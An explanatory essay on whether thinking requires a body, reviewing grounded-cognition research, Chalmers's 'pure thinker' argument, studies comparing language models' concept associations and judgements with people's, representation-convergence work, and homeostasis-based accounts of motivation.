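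The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) proposed that having a concept means partly re-enacting perception. Someone who hears that there is a cup on the table reuses fragments of earlier experiences of cups and tables. People can also recombine these fragments to think about things they have never seen, such as a dragon. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) explains how the theory accounts for the concept "true". A person compares the imagined cup with the one they see, and the experience of finding a match becomes the basis of the concept. On this theory, a system that has never perceived anything has no experiences to re-enact.

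### Strong and weak versions

Hardly anyone denies that having a body affects how people think. The disagreement is about how much further to go.

| Claim | What would follow for a system without a body |
|---|---|
| The body influences how people think | It may think differently from people |
| Some human thinking partly consists in bodily or sensory processes | It would lack some kinds of human thought |
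| All human thinking does | It could not think as people do, but it might think in some other way |
| All possible thinking does | It could not think |

Only the last claim rules out thought in every system without a body. Experiments on people can support at most the third claim, since they don't show what other kinds of mind are possible. According to Chalmers, even Barsalou, who thinks all human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts without one.

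Researchers vary in how they use the terms "embodied cognition" and "grounded cognition". *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary, gives current definitions of both that 93% of voting researchers endorsed. "Embodied cognition" now refers to theories on which concepts consist *exclusively* of sensory and motor features. "Grounded cognition" is the view that concepts contain such features, often along with more abstract ones. By these definitions, the field has moved towards grounded cognition, the weaker view. Friedrich and colleagues say that most researchers now accept a hybrid theory, in which people use both sensorimotor and abstract representations, depending on the task. Chalmers reads the evidence in the same way and adds that, for mathematics, it strongly favours representations that aren't tied to any sense.

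### Evidence from brains and reaction times

When people hear "lick", "pick" or "kick", activity increases in the parts of the brain that help plan movements of the mouth, arms or legs. For verbs such as "give", it increases on the left side of the brain in right-handed people and on the right side in left-handed people. Fuchs considers such findings strong support for the embodied view.

These results show that the motor system is active, but not that understanding depends on it. Someone might understand "kick" first and then think of kicking, much as seeing a picture of a dog can bring the word "dog" to mind. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) therefore distinguishes three possibilities: simulation (re-enacting perception or movement) might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither necessary nor helpful.

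Many behavioural experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities either. In one, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky and then see a picture of an eagle. They recognise it faster when its wings are spread rather than folded. They may have formed a visual image while reading, or they may have stored the fact that the wings were spread in some abstract form, which would also speed up recognition.

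Another well-known experiment seemed to show that understanding a sentence involves preparing to move. People heard or read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" and "You handed Art the pen", and indicated that a sentence made sense by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. In an early study with 35 participants, responses were 155 milliseconds (about 9%) faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed data from 1,278 people. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. The team included both researchers who had first reported the effect, so hostility to the theory is unlikely to explain the result. Other versions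 of the experiment may still work, but this result removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence that the motor system helps people understand sentences.

Brain damage could provide better evidence, because it shows what happens when part of the motor system stops working. Many patients who have trouble moving also have trouble recognising actions. But their injuries usually extend beyond the motor system, and some also have problems with attention. A patient known as J.R. had increasing difficulty performing actions over three years as the brain areas that control movement wasted away. J.R. still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

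### People born without arms

If understanding a hand action required preparing to make it, people who have never had arms should find hand actions hard to understand, because they can't prepare an arm movement, even unconsciously. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments that tested this with people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. Despite some variation, the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered hand actions as efficiently as other people.

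People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, but not when that position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this as a sign that viewers silently imitate the movement. But the participants without typical arms showed the same pattern, so it can't be a reliable sign of imitation.

A later study had mixed results. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, added three participants to the original five, one of whom had neither arms nor legs. When an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, the group needed no more of the video than other people did to recognise them. The researchers then showed an actor as 12 moving dots, mostly at the joints. The table gives the median number of actions that people recognised out of 20, leaving out the participant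 without legs.

| | Actions with the arms | Other actions, such as walking backwards |
|---|---|---|
| People born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| Other people | 14 | 17 |

Both groups recognised nearly all of the arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions were familiar to them. The participant with neither arms nor legs did worse than other people on both kinds of dot display. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier concluded that the visual system could handle even these displays efficiently without imitation. They revised that conclusion and now think that silently imitating a movement helps when an action is hard to make out, perhaps by keeping it in memory for longer. This supports Ostarek and Bottini's second possibility, that simulation helps but isn't necessary.

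Understanding words for actions may not need motor experience either. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) asked two people with severely reduced arms to decide quickly whether verbs named concrete or abstract actions. The participants showed no detectable advantage for verbs naming things they had done, such as writing, over verbs naming things they had never done, such as shovelling. With only two participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and deciding that shovelling is a concrete action doesn't require knowing much about it.

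Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently. They may have compensated by developing unusually good vision, so the result doesn't prove that other people never use imitation. People born without arms could have compensated in the same way, but Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this unlikely, partly because some patients who lose control of their movements later in life, like J.R., also recognise actions normally.

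These people all have bodies that they can feel and move. One participant in the study of verbs uses his feet to write, type and eat with a fork. They have also all watched other people use their hands, and Ostarek and Bottini argue that they might understand a hand action by re-enacting what it looks like. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that people need *motor* simulation to understand actions, but not against the claim that they need simulation of some kind.

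People born blind judge the meanings of verbs such as "glimmer" and "sparkle" much as sighted people do, but they may relate these verbs to sounds or textures. The people tested in the studies of colour also had other senses. Testing the strongest claim, that thinking requires some sensory experience, would require a person who had never sensed anything, and no such person is known.

### The embodied view today

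The roboticists David Watkins and Stefanie Tellex defend a recent version of the embodied view in a forthcoming book chapter, which Brown University summarises in *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*. They argue that language models are extremely sophisticated "calculators" for words and are not truly intelligent. They also think Turing was wrong to treat language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence.

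Tellex and Watkins (2026) point out in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* that classic chess programs received the exact position of every piece, whereas a robot has to act to find out what is around it. The difference is less clear between robots and current software agents, which also have to act to get information.

Robots provide evidence that language models lack something, but doing badly in a body doesn't show that a system can't think without one. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a robot's high-level decisions and found that people still did better, even though the models have beaten people on many analytical tests. Epoch AI reports that robots are not yet reliable enough at harder physical tasks for widespread commercial use. Brooks notes that getting a robot to handle objects was already very hard in 1961.

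Engineers can also connect the same kind of model to very different bodies. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let language models control a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. If engineers can move a model from one body to another like this, any thinking it does is not tied to a particular body in the way an animal's may be.

Some recent defenders of embodiment make weaker claims than they seem to. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that AI needs embodiment to achieve real understanding, but they count a network router as embodied if it senses traffic, learns from it and manages it. By that standard, many software agents are already close to having bodies. Bakshi describes a strong thesis, on which physical limits and the energy needed to stay alive are part of intelligence, but he settles on the moderate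 claim that bodily experience gives a mind structures that it can't get from language alone. That claim might well be true even if language models think.

### The floating man

Chalmers argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, the claim that "thinking requires having had the capacity to sense". Centuries earlier, Thomas Aquinas wrote that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. But he and Aristotle applied the thesis only to human beings, since they held that God and other immaterial minds could think without senses. Chalmers is interested in the version that covers every possible thinker, because only that version would rule out thought in AI systems.

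He defines "sensing" broadly to include any input from outside, any sensory experience, any picture-like representation and the sense of one's own body. This makes the thesis easier to defend, because a thinker with even one of these would satisfy it. He adds that his arguments would work equally well against the claim that thinking requires being able to move.

In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man whom God creates fully formed, floating in empty space. The man's eyes are covered, he feels no air moving, and his limbs don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence, though he would know nothing of his body or anything outside it. Many readers take the story as an argument that the self is distinct from the body. Chalmers uses it to suggest that someone could think without sensing anything.

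The floating man is not quite what Chalmers needs, because he *could* see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he might feel his heartbeat or the position of his arms. Chalmers therefore imagines a pure thinker, which has never been able to sense and can't even form mental images. At first, it thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The argument is then:

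1. We can conceive of a being that thinks but has never been able to sense.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise, which Chalmers calls a "defeater".
3. There is no convincing defeater in this case.
4. Therefore, such a being is possible, and thinking does not require having been able to sense.

The most important kind of defeater would be a hidden essence of thinking. Scientists discovered that water is H₂O, and they might similarly discover that all human thinking depends on some process that requires the senses. We might then say that a machine without that process was only doing something similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking isn't so centred on humans, and that even if it were, a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks. He then considers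 several theories that might supply such an essence.

| Theory | What it claims | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Strong concept empiricism | Every concept partly consists of sensory experience or representation | This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two" |
| Strong externalism | Every thought partly depends on links with the thinker's surroundings | The Twin Earth argument works for "water" but not for two plus two |
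| Strong extended mind | All thinking partly consists in using tools outside the head | The usual argument for extended minds assumes that some thinking happens without such tools |
| Strong embodied or enactive mind | All thinking partly consists in bodily processes or movement | Arithmetic may require mental action, but probably not bodily action |

Each theory also has a weak version that applies only to *some* thinking. Chalmers accepts that several of these are plausible, but they don't rule out a pure thinker. He calls his replies quick and far from conclusive, and allows that someone might still discover a hidden essence.

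### What a pure thinker could think

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have many thoughts besides arithmetical ones. It could think "I think, therefore I am", suppose that something causes its thoughts, and wonder whether any other thinkers exist. It could consider a scientific theory about three unknown quantities that obey certain laws. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science to explain their patterns. Chalmers expects it to be mainly a "structuralist" thinker, one that understands how things relate to one another but not what they are like to experience.

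He then adds language to get a "pure thinker/talker", which can understand and produce text but has no sight, hearing or other ordinary senses. This is a closer parallel to a language model.

| Subject | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic and its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Structure of the outside world | It can form hypotheses | It can also learn from what others tell it |
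| Barack Obama, water | Only as whatever fits a description | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| "This" and "that" | At most for its own thoughts, perhaps also numbers | Also for text it receives, and perhaps for things another speaker has pointed out |
| Space | As mathematics, without the experience of it | Much the same |
| Red, loud, painful | Only in part | Only in part, though it can use the words knowledgeably |
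| Walking, dancing, riding a bicycle | Some theory, without the practical skill | More theory, but still without the skill |

Language helps most with particular people and substances, because a thinker/talker could refer to them through other speakers, as Luke does with Peano. It helps less with red. Chalmers compares the thinker/talker to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary can say a lot about red, but she gains a new concept of it when she leaves the room and sees it.

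### Whether conceivability is enough

People can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Before October 2026, computer scientists could easily conceive that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. It is false, and a false mathematical statement of this kind could not have been true. Chalmers's principle allows for such cases, because the refutation is a defeater. But nobody could refute the hypothesis for years, so failing to find a defeater may be weak evidence that something is possible.

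It is also hard to be sure what we are imagining. Someone who pictures the floating man probably pictures an adult like themselves, who learned to count on their fingers and was later put in the dark. Chalmers's arithmetical being avoids some of this difficulty but raises another, because a pocket calculator can add one and one and nobody supposes that it thinks. Chalmers offers no positive theory of what gives a thought its content, so he can't easily answer a critic who says that he has only imagined a better calculator.

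Even so, Chalmers's opponents have the harder case to make, because they claim that *no possible* being could think without senses or a body, and evidence about people can't establish that. The fact that every known thinker has a body doesn't help much either, since until recently every known chess player had one too. Chalmers's argument probably doesn't prove that a pure thinker is possible, but it shows that his opponents need a reason that applies to all minds, and none of the five theories clearly supplies one.

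A supporter of the strong view has to say, for example, that the Claude model wasn't thinking when it found the core of the proof that refuted the hypothesis. This is consistent if they define thinking as a bodily process, but then we learn very little about what a system can work out from whether it thinks. People who want to know that could ask how well the system does whatever it does instead of thinking.

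### From possible minds to actual systems

A mind without senses may be possible even if nobody could build one. Avicenna's man comes into existence fully formed, so he never has to learn anything, and senses seem to matter most for learning. Chalmers himself thinks that a human being born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. Thinking might therefore require senses in every actual person, though not in every possible mind. Even if thinking doesn't require senses, developers might find no practical way to train a system to think without them.

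Language models are in a better position than the floating man because they can learn from text by people who could see and move. Whether this is enough to produce thought depends on what training does inside a model, and we can't find that out by imagining a pure thinker.

Chalmers rejects the argument that language models can't think because they lack senses. He does not argue that they do think, and he sets aside other objections, such as that thought requires biology, or that language models have no consciousness and don't intend to communicate anything. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about pure thinkers and still believe that no current AI system thinks.

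Chalmers also asks whether senses would improve a model's thinking about other things. OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without images on law exams and similar tests, and the two typically scored the same or close to it. Chalmers expects a powerful enough model to answer text questions about equally well whether it gets the same information in words or pictures. An ideally rational Mary might likewise answer every question about red as well before leaving her room as after. If so, no one could tell from a system's answers whether it fully grasped the concept.

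## How the concepts and judgements of language models differ from human ones

Language models answer some questions differently from people, and researchers have measured several of these differences. The lack of a body may not explain them all. Language models also differ from people in learning by predicting text, in their later training as helpful assistants, and in the design of their networks. Any of these could produce a difference that looks like the effect of having no body.

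### What comes to mind

A person who hears the word "art" might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe, as well as abstract ideas such as creativity. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether 21 language models produce similar associations for abstract words. They repeated two experiments that psychologists had run on people.

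In the first experiment, each model listed four things for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. The second experiment used different words and categories and asked for five things per word. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category, then checked whether these shares varied from word to word as people's did. If people often mention feelings for "grief" and rarely for "theory", a humanlike model should do the same.

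The table gives the correlations with people's answers, including those from a third experiment described below. The last row shows how closely one group of people would match another.

| | 293 abstract nouns | 236 abstract words | 119 concrete words | Ratings of 751 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Worst model | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Another group of people | 0.97 | 0.91 | above 0.9 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

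In the first experiment, the models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Overall, they mentioned senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, ranked first, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.30. On abstract words, models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

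The sorting program is unlikely to explain the gap, because the average correlation changed by only about 0.01 when people re-sorted the answers of three models. Even for concrete words, the best model score was far below the human score, so Chlapanis and colleagues' view that the gap is specific to abstract concepts seems too strong.

The human figures make the gap look larger than it is, however. They compare the average of one group with the average of another, and averages are much steadier than individuals. If two individuals' answers correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about

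R = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the second experiment, about 30 people answered for each word and R was 0.91, so r was about 0.25. One person's answers would correlate with the group's average at roughly the square root of r, or 0.5. The best model's 0.36 is still lower, even though averaging ten runs had made its answers less noisy. But the gap between 0.36 and 0.5 is much smaller than the gap between 0.36 and 0.91.

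### Knowing something without mentioning it

In the third experiment, the same models rated how strongly 751 nouns related to each of 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at 0.89 in their main text but at 0.78 in an appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best model matched people's ratings almost as well as a second group of people would.

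Larger models' ratings generally matched people's more closely, especially for the senses. The sensory ratings of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of −0.16 with people's in the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.73 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The models remained weak on movement, as Xu, Peng and colleagues had found in older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's movement ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, and larger models weren't reliably better.

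The contrast suggests that models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. Someone might likewise describe a funeral as a ceremony with a coffin and a burial, and mention grief only when asked how the guests felt. The researchers also found features, or patterns of activity, inside two small Gemma models that tracked people's ratings on most of the dimensions. When they strengthened a feature linked to social life, the share of social answers rose by 14.7 percentage points. The information was therefore in the network and could affect the lists, but strengthening the feature didn't make the lists humanlike.

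The lack of a body could be part of the reason language models mention feelings less often than people do. People who have been treated unfairly remember their anger, so it may come to mind when they hear "justice", while a model has no such memory. If this were the whole reason, we would expect models to mention sights and movements less often too, and they don't.

Chlapanis and colleagues emphasise another plausible cause, training on prediction, which rewards a model for learning which words go together. Later training may also matter. Developers train assistants to give informative answers, so an assistant asked about "justice" may give something close to a definition. ChatGPT's frequent replies that it has no biological body interfered with an earlier study, which shows that such training can affect this kind of test.

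Chlapanis and colleagues expect that neither larger models nor better training on text will close the gap. Their results fit the prediction about size, but the one about training is doubtful. Wu and colleagues brought one model's sensory ratings much closer to people's by training it on other ratings, which are only text and numbers. Training on people's lists might work similarly, though the model might only learn what to put on a list.

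### Judging news sources

People and models can also reach the same judgement for different reasons. Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six language models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable (*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, 2025). They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers check outlets against fixed standards of accuracy and openness.

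The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets, and two models wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models made this mistake more often with outlets on the political right than with those in the centre or on the left. The researchers suggest that extremist language and false claims often occur together in training text, so the models may reject reliable outlets that use similar words. They don't take the pattern as evidence that the models hold partisan views.

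The models didn't always need to read the page. Gemini 1.5 Flash got an accuracy score of 0.78 when given only the web address, compared with 0.86 when it had the page. It had presumably learned something about many of the outlets in training. A person who has heard of a newspaper can also judge it by reputation, but that isn't an assessment of what the page says.

Loru and colleagues compared how 50 non-experts and agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash judged news outlets. Each person and agent chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured openness about ownership, which people often ranked last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

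The two groups also judged 27 Italian outlets differently, with the agents rejecting 77% of those that people considered reliable. But the people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's, while the agents at least identified all the unreliable outlets. So the models agreed with experts and used different criteria from non-experts. Their ranking of ownership was also closer to the practice of professional fact-checkers. No experts took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show that models and experts reach the same verdicts by different methods.

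Loru and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations between words where people use judgement. Their evidence is indirect. It is mainly how well the models did when given only the address, and the keywords they gave for their verdicts, such as "misinformation" and "transparency", which a human reviewer might also give.

The lack of a body has little obvious bearing on these results, since assessing a newspaper's ownership doesn't depend on bodily experience. It could matter for judging manipulative language, because a human reader may notice that an article is making them angry. Loru and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that models lack the feelings that would make tone matter. A simpler explanation of the results is that the models were trained on fact-checkers' recommendations, which most of the 50 people had not read.

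### How much text each learner needs

A child who hears 30,000 words a day, a generous estimate, has heard about 110 million by the age of ten. The Llama 3 models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied were each trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. If four tokens make three words on average, that is over 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child hears in those ten years.

Current models learn language from text much less efficiently than children learn it from speech. On Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, this counts against their being intelligent. It also means we can infer little about how children learn English from how a model learned it.

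The figures don't show that children need fewer words than models because they have bodies. Children also start with brains that evolution has shaped, while models start with random numbers, and children have people who answer them and respond to what they are looking at. Sight can't be the main reason, because children born blind also learn to talk without hearing trillions of words. Hearing, touch, movement, conversation and an inborn readiness for language are all still possible explanations.

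The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 also don't show how many a model needs to learn language. Llama 3 learned to write programs and discuss tax law too, skills we don't expect of a ten-year-old. A fairer test would be to train a model on 110 million words and compare its grammar and vocabulary with a child's. Researchers could then add video and sound recorded from a child's point of view and measure how many fewer words the model needed.

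### Concepts that may not match ours

These experiments all compare models with human categories, so they can show that a model departs from the human pattern but not what pattern it follows instead. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's internal states may be "partly or fully alien". Human concepts persisted because they helped people get food, avoid danger and cooperate, whereas a model's states persisted because they helped it predict tokens or earn high ratings. The distinctions most useful for prediction or high ratings may not be the ones people use, even though people wrote the training text.

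Othello-GPT's concepts differ slightly from human ones, because it represents discs as "mine" and "yours" where most people would think of them as black and white. Researchers can easily translate between the two once they think to try it. Other internal states might combine features in ways that no human language has a word for, and researchers who looked only for familiar concepts would miss them.

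The suggestion could also apply to systems with bodies. A robot that learned only to sort parcels might divide up the world strangely too, because its goals would be very different from a human's. The suggestion also assumes that language models' internal states have contents at all, which Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for but many of their critics deny.

Their general point is hard to dispute, since different training can produce different concepts, but it is harder to say how different those concepts are in practice. A model can better predict what people will write about oranges if it tracks the distinctions people make. Training it to predict text would therefore make its concepts more like ours, at least for subjects that people write about often.

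### Whether capable models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that capable networks are converging on a single representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out what that world is like from either.

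They give three reasons to expect this. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one that does a single task. Larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The team also proves that certain learners would converge in an idealised world. These learners treat two things as similar to the extent that

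log [P(a and b occur together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

is high, where P is a probability. Suppose oranges appear in 10% of scenes, knives in 10%, and both in 2%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in only 1%, so the score is log 2. Counting in photographs and counting in descriptions would give the same score if every scene had exactly one photograph and one description and neither left anything out.

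Huh and colleagues admit that real descriptions leave out a great deal. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real networks, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten whose captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. A picture scores 0.3 if three of the ten match, and the overall score is the average across all the pictures. Chance would give about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better matched vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a strong match with some noise or a poor one.

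Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that larger networks can score higher on many measures of similarity just because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to see what unrelated data would score. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The models' representations still became more alike in which items were near neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

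Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a set of about 1,000 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may simply be the other vehicles, and both models find them. With millions, the vision model can find cars in the same position, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make. When the team increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) correctly argues that at least part of this fall is an effect of scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so networks can agree on fine detail if they learned from the same kind of data.

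Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250. They compare the two kinds of model to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, such as a tick that responds to heat and a bat that navigates by echoes.

They also found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer came with a closer match to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are accurate and informative, even when they are cut to a tenth of their length. The match between text and vision models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their result is little evidence about fine detail.

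The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, which is that a network trained only on text and one trained only on images will group things in broadly similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that this similarity doesn't justify conclusions about a single underlying reality, but the modest version doesn't depend on such conclusions.

The remaining gap between text and vision models probably comes from their different training data. It can't come from the lack of a body, because neither kind has one. If learning from pictures and learning from text produce models that differ this much in fine detail, a system that learned by handling objects might differ from both. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has not shown the same convergence, which they attribute partly to a shortage of varied data.

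### Comparisons with the brain

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if good representations of the world converge, and brains have good ones, better models should resemble brains more closely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared LLaMA3-70B, which was trained on text, with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of objects.

Researchers took a language model that had never processed an image, gave it a verbal description of each object, and recorded its internal state. They then fitted a simple formula that used this state to predict how each small region of the brain responded to an image of the object. The formula worked across much of the visual system, and best in areas that respond to particular categories such as faces, places and bodies. It even worked to some extent in the areas that handle the first stages of vision.

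This is good evidence that the model and the brain share information, but weaker evidence that they organise it alike, because the formula could use whichever parts of the model's state were useful and ignore the rest. In the early visual areas, the model also did worse than a set of vectors that researchers derived from people's judgements of similarity. Those vectors and the model's states differed most on colour, followed by texture and shape.

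Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that people born blind also differ most from sighted people in what they know about colour. This suggests the model's weakness comes from never having seen anything rather than from lacking a body as such, so a camera might fix it.

### How to separate the causes

Comparing models with people can't show which difference causes a result, because they differ in all these respects at once. It is better to compare models that differ in only one. Koepke and colleagues came close to this for later training. When they left out every language model that had received any, the remaining ones still failed to follow the predicted trend, so training as an assistant doesn't explain that result. It could still explain the missing feelings in the lists. To find out, researchers would have to give a model the same test before and after that training.

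Chlapanis and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, a text model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and versions of similar size that also take images. The table gives each model's correlation with people, which allows a rough comparison of models with and without image input.

| | 8 billion parameters, text only | 8 billion, with images | 4 billion, text only | 4 billion, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
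| Listing, 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Listing, 119 concrete words | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Rating 751 nouns | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Training on images did not make these models more humanlike overall. We can't conclude that it made them worse, because the versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

The effect of architecture is harder to assess because almost all current language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of web text. Their resemblance to one another could come from either. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that models that learn to predict changes in a scene converge only up to a limit, which depends on their architecture. Researchers could train a different kind of network on the same text and see whether its lists looked more human, or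 keep the network and text the same and replace prediction with another goal.

To test the effect of a body, researchers could give three copies of one model the same amount of extra training. The first would train on more text, the second on recordings of human-controlled robots, and the third by controlling a robot and learning from its own attempts. All three would then list what they associate with "justice" and "orange" and judge the same news sources. If the second and third copies became equally humanlike and the first did not, sensory data would be enough to produce the change. If only the third did, acting through a body would matter. Engineers already build robot models by training an existing model further on robot data, so a simple version of the experiment would only require testing one of these models before and after that training.

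Even a clear failure would leave open the possibility that a living body matters. Feelings were the most obvious omission from the models' lists, and a robot arm with a camera can't feel its pulse quicken or its stomach tighten. To test whether such sensations matter, researchers could compare people who notice their own heartbeat and breathing much less than others do with those who notice them more. If the first group also mentioned fewer feelings when asked about "justice", that would support the explanation based on a living body.

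## Motives in a system with no body to keep alive

Feelings have practical uses in a living body. Hunger gives an animal the goal of eating, pain stops it from walking on a broken leg, and fatigue makes it rest before it collapses. Some scientists think human intelligence exists to serve needs like these. If they are right, a system with no body to keep alive would have little reason to think or act. The claim also matters for prediction, because we often guess what a person or animal will do from what it needs.

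### Homeostasis and feeling

A body survives only if its temperature, blood sugar and water stay within narrow limits. Homeostasis is the process that keeps them there, mostly through feedback. When we get too hot, for example, we sweat, which cools us down.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that feelings grew out of this regulation. The brain receives signals from the organs about the state of the body, and we experience some of them as thirst, warmth or unease. Thirst feels bad because a lack of water threatens the body, and the discomfort makes us look for a drink. Damasio also argued that the body helps us make decisions. If a choice once turned out badly, a similar choice may bring back a bodily reaction, such as a tight stomach, that steers us away before we have worked out why. He called these reactions somatic markers. Ma and Narayanan take the theory to imply that rationality,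 and so intelligence, requires a body that regulates itself.

Damasio's evidence included patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in everyday life. This is a good reason to think that feelings help people decide. But the patients kept much of what intelligence tests measure, so their cases are weak evidence that all intelligence depends on feelings.

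A need can determine how much something is worth to an animal. Suppose an animal's energy should be at 100, and the harm from falling short is the square of the shortfall. A meal that adds 10 units reduces the harm by 900 if the animal's energy is at 50 (50² − 40²), but only by 100 if it is at 90 (10² − 0²). The hungrier animal therefore has nine times as much reason to take a risk for the same meal.

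Maturana and Varela went further than Damasio by regarding living itself as a form of cognition. They described a living thing as a system that keeps producing the parts it is made of, so in their view a bacterium has cognition and a language model doesn't, even if it can prove many theorems. This view might help us predict what each will try to do, because a bacterium reliably acts in ways that keep it alive. But like the enactive theories that developed partly from their work, it doesn't help us determine which of the two can solve a problem.

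### Internal embodiment

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Damasio co-wrote, divides embodiment into two kinds. External embodiment means sensing the physical world and acting in it. Internal embodiment means continuously tracking one's own internal state, as people do when they notice they are tired or thirsty. AI researchers have worked mostly on external embodiment. A robot with cameras and arms may have no internal embodiment, and sensors in its joints help only partly, because they measure the position of its limbs but not what it needs.

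The team proposes giving AI systems functional equivalents of bodily states. A system might have variables for energy, heat stress and arousal that change over time and affect how rewarding each action is. UCLA Health's article about the *Neuron* version, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, also mentions signals for uncertainty, confidence and processing load. These signals would not have to copy human biology.

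Kadambi and colleagues also suggest new tests. In one, an agent would have to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or finding food, even when this interfered with its assigned task. In a second, one agent's condition would affect another's, and researchers would see whether the agents helped each other. They cite an earlier study in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked this way.

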